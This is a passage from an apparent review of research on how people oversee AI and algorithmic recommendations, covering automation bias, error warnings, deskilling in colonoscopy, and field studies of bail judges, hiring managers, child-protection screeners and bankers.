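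Even one failure can make people more careful for a while. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes an experiment in which half of 88 students saw a diagnostic aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of a session. The aid then gave all the students either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. Of the students who had seen the early failure, 4.5% followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others. The number of correct diagnoses made no clear difference. In the longer, two-hour sessions, students who had seen the early failure continued to check more of the relevant information than the others (97% against 92%), even as their trust in the aid partly recovered.

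More checking did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information that contradicted it, and four of those five seem not to have taken it in. An employer who counts the documents a reviewer opens would miss this problem.

The simulation also made failures hard to overlook, because the alarm stayed on after a wrong repair. Early errors had no lasting effect in the emissions experiment, where nobody pointed them out. Practice probably has to include feedback to be useful.

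These results seem to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a well-known review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), which concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey worked on both the review and the experiments. The findings are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated, since some trained students still followed wrong advice. But the experiments involved small groups of students using a simulator, where a careful check could determine the right answer in each case. That is often impossible in hiring or medicine.

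### Warnings about errors

A warning is much easier to provide than practice, and its wording can matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to classify tissue samples from patients with an invented disease, based on the proportions of dark and light cells. An AI suggested an answer for the first 60 images. Its mistakes were all of one kind, either wrongly finding disease or wrongly ruling it out. Participants then classified 25 images alone so that the researchers could see whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

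In the first experiment, with 175 participants, some read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some nothing about its accuracy. The first two statements mean the same thing, but the one about errors did more to stop people from following wrong suggestions and from repeating the AI's bias when they worked alone. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also reduced the bias people acquired.

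The third experiment added a group who worked without AI throughout. People given both the AI and a warning still made more errors than this group, so the warning removed only part of the harm. Whether the AI wrongly found disease or wrongly ruled it out made no significant difference.

People did better without this AI, so a warning that only led them to ignore it would have improved their results. If an AI is more accurate than its reviewers, the same warning could do harm by leading them to reject good advice. The wording effect suggests this risk, since "20% wrong" and "80% correct" give readers the same information, and neither helps them tell which suggestions are wrong. A warning may be more useful if it prompts people to check suggestions against clear evidence. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a warning increased some kinds of checking but did not clearly improve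 participants' choices.

### What people know about AI

Reliance on AI does not seem to rise or fall steadily with general knowledge of it. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Russia and China. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least AI background were slightly more likely to reject the AI's advice. Those with a little more background tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most.

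Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand. If they are right, a short course could turn a wary beginner into an overconfident one. But 80% of their score measured exposure to AI, half from hearing about it and half from having experience with it. Only 20% came from a two-question knowledge quiz, and just 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions correctly. The researchers also did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people with more background may have differed in other ways.

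Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where all cadets learn about AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer the AI suggested | 3.9% | 9.0% |
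| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These shares cover all the rounds, and the AI was wrong in about half of them. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice 8% of the time and the public 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion. This is reasonable in principle, because someone who seldom changes their mind will resist both good and bad advice. However, the study's figures for aversion are doubtful. If the AI was right in about half the rounds, both groups failed to switch in about 90% of those rounds, which is hard to believe unless the figure includes people who already had the right answer. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their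 totals are about as large as the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice.

The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is more convincing, but AI education may not be the reason for it. The cadets scored much higher than the public on AI background, yet these scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. Cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, while the public managed 52%, hardly better than guessing. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for these practice scores, but it could still reflect military training, motivation or the three years between the two surveys.

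One result does suggest that cadets paid attention to evidence of reliability. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is generally sensible, although in this experiment the well-tested advisers were right no more often than the others.

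Doctors with considerable AI training can still be vulnerable to AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the AI.

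Physicians who received unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% for quality of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some recommendations with inserted errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, first-choice accuracy in those cases differed by about 29 percentage points.

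Physicians in the trial were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. Some of the gap between the groups may come from lacking good advice rather than following bad advice. A physician who recognised an error and ignored it would still have had to solve the case alone, while physicians in the other group had a correct recommendation to help them.

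### Professional expertise

Knowledge of the task offers some protection from wrong advice, as the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study showed. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a stronger effect among 20 radiology residents who assessed breast-imaging cases. The odds of an error caused by the AI's wrong estimates were about 91% lower for residents at the higher training level. The sample was so small that the true effect could be much smaller, and the residents read written descriptions instead of images.

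Less experienced people may also gain more from good advice. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that AI support was especially promising for inexperienced clinicians, provided it was accurate. Across all clinicians, 62.5% of diagnoses were right when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Participants were somewhat more confident with the AI's help, but their confidence was not related to whether the AI was right. An employer who assigns novices to review an AI may therefore see the largest improvement on ordinary cases but have the least protection when the AI fails.

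Experience in a job does not necessarily make people better at catching a machine's errors. In a 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to make errors of omission. People who have long worked with reliable equipment may come to expect an alarm when something is wrong.

### Whether using AI weakens the skill to check it

Reviewers could also lose expertise because the AI does the work that once kept them in practice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate a task have fewer chances to look for evidence, compare explanations and notice when something seems wrong. Beginners may never develop these skills. Experts can struggle just outside their own field, for example when an experienced programmer uses an AI agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

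Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's responses to their output. If reviewers become worse at spotting errors and approve more of them, that training may reward the AI for repeating those errors. Reviewers with weaker skills would then be checking a less reliable system.

Some of the evidence for this argument concerns how people think while using AI rather than what they can do without it. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model had lower brain connectivity. This may mean only that they put less effort into those essays. A reviewer can start trying harder at once, but may need months of practice to recover a lost skill.

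Colonoscopy is a better test, because researchers can measure how doctors perform when the AI is off. The AI marks possible growths on the video during the examination, and the doctor has to find any that it misses. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% in examinations they did without the AI.

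The drop is large, but the study was observational. Zhou points out that the patients differed between the two periods and that it is unclear how the researchers selected them. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference does not explain the drop. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find, and there were too few examinations to show which doctors got worse. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the extra misses may have been mostly smaller or less dangerous growths.

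Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. Across 5,013 examinations, they recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
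| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

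The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian study also did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding them. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the average of 17 months between their "before" and "after" examinations, which may have hidden some loss of skill.

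A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered three years and more than 4,700 examinations at one centre. According to the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors did not get worse at unassisted examinations after the centre introduced the AI system, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the research team included developers of the system, and Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over three years anyway. The evidence from colonoscopy therefore doesn't establish that AI causes a lasting loss of skill, although the Polish results are a good reason to keep measuring unassisted performance.

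It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to other reviewers. Doctors in all three studies still examined patients themselves, and throughout the Polish and Okumura studies they did some examinations without AI. A caseworker who only approves an AI's drafts gets much less practice and might lose more skill.

### How long the benefits of training last

No published experiment appears to have tested whether training helps people catch AI errors weeks or months later. The Berlin experiments followed people for at most two hours after they saw the aid fail, and Vicente and Matute tested participants on just 25 images after the AI's help ended. West Point cadets study for years, but comparing them with the public can't separate the effect of their training from other differences between the groups.

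Research on other skills suggests that a single course would not be enough. A 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that people lose more of a skill the longer they go without using it, and that the loss is greater for mental tasks than for physical ones. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites that review and an American rule that requires airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. An employer could similarly require reviewers to decide some cases without AI every few months, but no study has established how many cases they would need.

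## What field studies in courts, hiring and public services show

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong. Participants often had little to lose, and many were new to the task. Field studies follow people in their own jobs, where a bad decision can keep someone in jail or leave a child in danger. They can show whether overrides help in practice but are harder to interpret.

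### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail before trial. Court records later show whether a released defendant missed a hearing or committed an offence, but nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, and a judge releases 80 and detains 20. Of the 80 released, 12 (15%) miss court or commit an offence. If ten of the 20 detained would have done the same, the judge detained unusually risky people, but if only one would have, they were safer than those released. The records would be the same in both cases, because they can't show what detained defendants would have done if released.

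This problem can make the raw data almost useless. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) calculated the share of judges in one American city who did worse than an algorithm. It ranged from 0% to 98% under the two most extreme assumptions, that every detained defendant would have caused trouble if released or that none would have.

Reviewers may also have information the algorithm lacks. Someone who takes a call about a neglected child hears what the caller says, while the software may have only the family's records. An override that looks wrong from those records alone may therefore be right.

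Results also depend on what researchers compare. Suppose caseworkers make the right decision 70% of the time alone, the software is right 80% of the time, and caseworkers using the software are right 76% of the time. Researchers who compare caseworkers with and without the software will conclude that it helps, while those who compare caseworkers using the software with the software alone will conclude that human discretion does harm. Both conclusions are correct, and this difference explains some of the apparent conflict between field studies.

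### Managers who hired against a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, using the answers that best predicted performance. They encouraged managers to consider the ratings but did not make them binding.

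The main measure of success was how long new employees stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and the first weeks were paid training. New employees stayed about 25% longer after the firms introduced the test, so managers hired better with the test than without it.

The researchers then counted exceptions, in which a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and passed over a higher-rated one. They divided this count by the largest number of exceptions possible, given the applicants and the number of jobs. For example, a manager who has two green and two yellow applicants and hires one of each has made one exception. Hiring both yellow applicants would have made four, so this manager's exception rate is 25%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

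Across 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6–7% shorter stays. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above average.

Some applicants whom managers passed over got a job at the same firm later, which gives partial evidence of how passed-over applicants would have done. Green and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed 12–14% longer than the red applicant hired first. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is imprecise. The exceptions do not seem to have brought in faster workers either, although only six of the firms supplied output data.

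These results don't show that every exception was a mistake. The researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have happened because green applicants turned down offers. They compared managers within the same location and adjusted for the mix of applicants, which reduces but does not eliminate this problem. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. In their model, bias covers both a preference for certain applicants and overconfidence after an interview. The term does not cover dislike of the test, which the study did not measure.

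### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

The judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied had a narrower task than a hiring manager. The law required them to release most defendants while minimizing missed hearings and new arrests, and to consider nothing else. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended detention for about the riskiest 16%. The 62 judges overrode it in 18% of 37,855 cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

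The researchers estimated what detained defendants would have done if released by using court schedules, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone, so their cases show how typical defendants behave when almost none are jailed. The researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100% to estimate how often defendants would have missed court or been arrested if everyone had been released. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score.

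| Who goes free | Share released | Missed court or new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (estimate) | 100% | 14.7% |
| Defendants with the lowest risk scores (estimate) | 84.5% | 13.8% |
| Defendants the judges released (actual) | 83% | 15.9% |

The judges did worse than the algorithm would have at almost the same release rate. They also seem to have done slightly worse than chance, because releasing people at random would give the same 14.7% misconduct rate as releasing everyone. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate and found that discretion raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. They estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 69% did worse than random release, though the 69% figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

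Some of these failures may reflect defendants' finances as well as judges' predictions. The study counts people who could not pay bail as detained, so if a judge set bail for two equally risky defendants, the richer one might go free while the poorer one stayed in jail, even if the judge did not intend that difference.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them, so the researchers compared 43 judges who had very probably done worse than the algorithm with the remaining 19. Some of those 19 probably did worse than the algorithm too, but as a group they did better.

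The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. The two groups also had similar experience and politics, although former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group. The main difference seems to have been how judges used information that the algorithm ignored. The weaker judges held a missing telephone number or an out-of-state address against defendants, though neither predicted much. They also set money bail about ten percentage points more often, while the stronger judges more often ordered supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol.

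The weaker judges also reacted more to shocking cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though the case gave them almost no information about those defendants. The stronger judges' release rate hardly changed after such cases.

Angelova and colleagues also surveyed 28 of the judges about what they considered when setting bail. The stronger judges gave more weight to defendants' finances, mental health and drug use. The researchers report that the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, but for race itself the difference was two of 17 weaker judges against none of 11 stronger ones. The survey did not ask what judges thought of the algorithm, so we don't know whether the judges who used it badly were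 the ones who disliked it.

### Sentencing judges with a different aim

An override that worsens an outcome by one measure may be deliberate. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines sentencing in Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, a low score produced a recommendation against jail or prison, which judges could ignore.

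The scores did affect sentences. In the 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just above and below the cutoff, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those who received the lenient recommendation were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of the lenient recommendations, and total incarceration did not change. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

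Judges' leniency toward young defendants is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so they receive high risk scores, but judges have traditionally considered them less to blame. Judges' use of the scores made young defendants four percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. The judges may consider this leniency just, even though it counts as an error when decisions are assessed only by later crimes. The researchers' simulations suggest that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

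Judges' discretion was more harmful in other cases. The scores did not appear to widen racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because judges there gave black defendants harsher sentences than white defendants with the same score.

The scores also reduced average sentences for people convicted of sex offences, even though the guidelines used them only to permit longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political criticism for being lenient, much as Albright argues that a lenient recommendation shifted blame away from bail judges in Kentucky.

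Judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The researchers take this as a sign that judges did not find the scores useful, but they are inferring an attitude from behaviour. Judges might also have followed the scores less because they had learned which ones to discount, or because new judges had replaced those who were there when the system began.

### Child-protection workers who improved on a score

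Two studies of child protection give a more favourable picture of human discretion. In both, workers used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

The first took advantage of a fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a database error sometimes made the software read parts of a family's record as zero, so that workers saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been. Call screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. (If a child's risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, a screener needed approval not to investigate.)

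The screeners may not have recognised these scores as errors. Someone who ignored the tool and read only the family's file would also disagree with the tool more often when its score did not match the file. But screeners as a group did change their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

Screeners were also well placed to catch this type of error. They could see the family's records and hear the allegation, so they could notice when a score looked too low for a family with a long history. A flaw in how the model weighed those records would have been harder to spot. A "wrong" score here means one that differed from the score the software should have shown, so a child with a correctly calculated low score may still have been in danger.

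The study used records of decisions, which cannot show what screeners thought of the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the score covered only one part of the decision, so a screener could trust it completely and still give more weight to the information from the call.

The second study, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), was a randomised trial at an American child-protection agency where teams of about five met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. For a randomly chosen set of families, the team could look up a score that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. Consulting the score was voluntary, and teams did so in at least 73% of those decisions.

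The researchers avoided much of the problem of unseen outcomes by using hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. In a sample of 4,681, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower when teams had access to the score. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, so the teams seem to have made better choices about which families to investigate.

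They did not do this by following the score mechanically, because children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score freed teams from searching for family history and led them to discuss what had changed in the family since earlier reports. Teams with the score also investigated fewer low-risk Black children, but Black children made up only about 4% of the sample.

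The trial compared teams with the score to teams without it, whereas the bail study compared judges to an algorithm working alone. Legal and practical constraints meant the trial could not let the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed and concluded that teams with the score would probably have done better than the algorithm. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the reduction in injuries, because it depends on a simulation.

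If the estimate is right, a likely reason is that the teams had more to add than the bail judges. The algorithm used only past records, while the teams also had the new allegation. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Almog points out that managers in the trial encouraged teams to consult the tool and that workers learned what information they had that the tool lacked. This may have reduced any embarrassment about using it. It could also have prevented the double counting that misled radiologists who read an X-ray alongside an AI's prediction from the same image. But all the teams with access to the score worked under these conditions, so the trial can't show how much the training or encouragement mattered.

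### A banker's final say

People affected by a decision may also respond differently when they know that a person has reviewed it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this at a large German savings bank. They first asked 27 bankers to recommend whether customers should invest in each of ten personal loans. The loans were real and had already been repaid or defaulted on, so the right answers were known. For each loan, the bankers made a recommendation, saw an AI's risk rating and then made a final recommendation.

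The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's 30% of the time and were on average three percentage points less accurate, though this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.23). The researchers conclude that giving bankers the final say did not make the advice worse. But with only 27 bankers, the result is also compatible with an accuracy loss of about eight points. Since each recommendation was either to invest or not, the averages imply that the bankers corrected the AI in about 13.5% of cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in about 16.5%.

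The researchers then gave advice to 130 of the bank's customers, who were deciding whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans. Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to end up following the advice if they were told it came from a banker working with an AI rather than from an AI alone. On the four loans where both sources gave the same advice, 79% of decisions matched the banker-and-AI advice and 68% matched the AI-only advice.

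Customers don't seem to have thought that a banker and an AI together were more accurate. They followed the same advice about as often when the researchers attributed it to a banker without mentioning the AI as when they attributed it to both. A follow-up online experiment with 100 people suggested that a banker's involvement increased emotional trust in the advice without changing beliefs about its accuracy.

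Customers benefited from following the advice because most of it was good. Yang and colleagues warn that customers could lose money if a banker's involvement made them trust an unreliable AI. A reviewer can make people more willing to accept a decision without making it more accurate, which helps only when the system is sound.

### Attitudes, workload and rules

None of these studies tested whether reviewers' attitudes toward the software predicted the errors they caught. What they recorded about reviewers was mostly something else:

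| Study | Reviewers | Evidence about their thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | Hiring managers | None beyond hiring records |
| Angelova and colleagues | Bail judges | Survey on the factors they considered when setting bail |
| Stevenson and Doleac | Sentencing judges | Interviews, and inferences from sentences |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Call screeners | None beyond screening records |
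| Grimon and Mills | Child-protection teams | Notes from team discussions |
| Yang and colleagues | Bankers | Recommendations before and after seeing the AI's rating |

Override rates are easy to overinterpret without a measure of workers' attitudes. For example, from 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help each person could get. A counsellor asked a set list of questions, the software calculated a category from the answers, and the counsellor could change it. In a 2015 report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz found that counsellors changed the category in only about 0.6% of cases.

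Unless the software was almost always right, counsellors were missing most of its errors. For example, if 5% of its categories were wrong, they could have corrected at most 12% of those errors, even if every change they made was an improvement.

Panoptykon linked this low rate to a belief that the software was objective, a lack of time and a fear of trouble with supervisors. The rate alone can't show which of these reasons mattered most, so it doesn't necessarily mean counsellors trusted the software blindly. It may also understate their influence, because they entered the answers themselves and could change the category by recording an answer differently, without overriding anything.

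Rules don't always prevent overrides. The Allegheny screeners overrode some high scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval. They had information that could justify an exception, and they could explain it to the supervisor. By contrast, a Polish counsellor who wanted to change a category had to question a result calculated from answers the counsellor had just typed in.

Incentives can also change how often people follow an algorithm, presumably without changing their opinion of it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual decisions shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra compliance did little for public safety. The judges' opinion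 of the algorithm is unlikely to have risen and fallen within a few weeks. They probably had more to fear from releasing the wrong person while voters were paying attention.

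## Review procedures that depend less on attitude

Employers can't easily change what reviewers think of AI, but they can change what reviewers see, the order in which they see it, and how many cases each one handles. Such measures would be most useful if they helped both sceptics and enthusiasts. Many of them, however, reduce one kind of error (accepting wrong AI decisions or rejecting correct ones) while increasing the other.

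### Judging first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual decisions. One example is having reviewers answer before they see the AI's recommendation, as suggested earlier to reduce anchoring. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

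| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but overall accuracy rose by only one point. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so the improvement on those meals alone should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. The difference implies that people did about five points worse when the AI was right.

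The figures combine three designs, and only one asked people to answer first. People who trusted the AI more still followed its wrong advice more often. On the harder task of choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thought improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

A recent medical experiment was less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers call them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. All of them read that the AI had scored 96% in validation tests, but its actual accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before listening, while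 the other half answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first made no overall difference, but in the last block people who judged first were less accurate (52% against 65%). Every recommendation in that block was wrong, so *u* was 48% for people who judged first and 35% for the others. The effect of judging first varied significantly across the four blocks, but each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, so the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it is evidence against a large benefit.

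Participants who judged first were about as accurate unaided at the end as at the beginning, but from the second block on, average accuracy with the AI was lower than this unaided level. They still became less confident in their own answers, and this confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly. The results may not apply to ordinary errors, because real systems may fail more gradually and because, in the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with an image of a different recording.

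The two studies may differ because the AI's mistakes about meals were easier to check. The AI had overlooked an ingredient that was visible in the photograph, whereas a faint heart murmur is harder to be sure of. But people can abandon a good first answer even when the evidence is fairly clear. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In the first, 150 people read witness statements and rated a defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. When the AI's assessment contradicted the statements, 66% of those who judged before seeing it gave the right answer. After they saw it, only 43% did, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who saw it from the start. Few people adopted the AI's assessment, and most of those who answered wrongly chose "medium".

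An employer could keep a reviewer's first answer as separate evidence instead of inviting the reviewer to revise it. Agudo and colleagues propose that people decide first, the AI gives a second opinion, and another person or a committee settles disagreements, but their experiments did not test this arrangement.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations and confidence scores seem to have made little difference on average, although an explanation could help reviewers by exposing faulty reasoning, and a confidence score could show them which recommendations need a closer look. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. People with AI outperformed people alone by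 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Explanations and confidence scores had no significant effect.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people classified bird photographs with 81% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and people using the AI with 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI. Employers often introduce an AI because it outperforms their staff, and in that situation human review tends to lower accuracy.

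These averages cover very different experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss appears again in the same researchers' October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

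In the update, unlike in the 2024 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That could be because explanations help or because the experiments that used them differed in other ways. An explanation is useful only if reviewers can check it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided.

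Reviewers may also need to learn which explanations to believe. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants were told the right answers. When people using AI received explanations but no such feedback, they performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. When they received both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although the margin of error includes zero. None of the studies randomly varied feedback, so it is promising but not yet proven to help.

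### Easier corrections and fewer cases

The typing requirement in the emissions experiment made reviewers less willing to reject advice, so making corrections easier would probably make them more willing. This is worthwhile when missed errors would do serious harm, but it can lower accuracy when the AI is usually right.

Giving reviewers fewer cases could leave them more time for each one. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people anchor more on an AI's answer when time is short. An employer can reduce caseloads without hiring anyone by sending reviewers only the recommendations most likely to be wrong.

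Reviewing only the recommendations about which the AI is least confident could improve accuracy even if the reviewer does no better on each case. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier worked example, who misses 40% of errors and rejects 10% of correct recommendations, sees only the AI's 300 least confident recommendations, which contain 70 of its 100 errors. The reviewer fixes 42 errors and overrides 23 correct recommendations, so accuracy rises from the AI's 90% to 91.9%. Reviewing all 1,000 cases lowered it to 87%. However, 58 errors now get through instead of 40, so full review is still better if a missed error does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as a needless override. Selective review also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. It would fail badly in a breakdown like the one in the heart-sound experiment if the AI remained confident throughout.

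*AutoAnalysis* found that dividing work between people and AI was associated with better results, measured against both people alone and whichever of the two did better alone. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory.

### A second reviewer

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on what happens when the two disagree. The table assumes that each reviewer has the same error rates as in the worked example and that their mistakes are independent:

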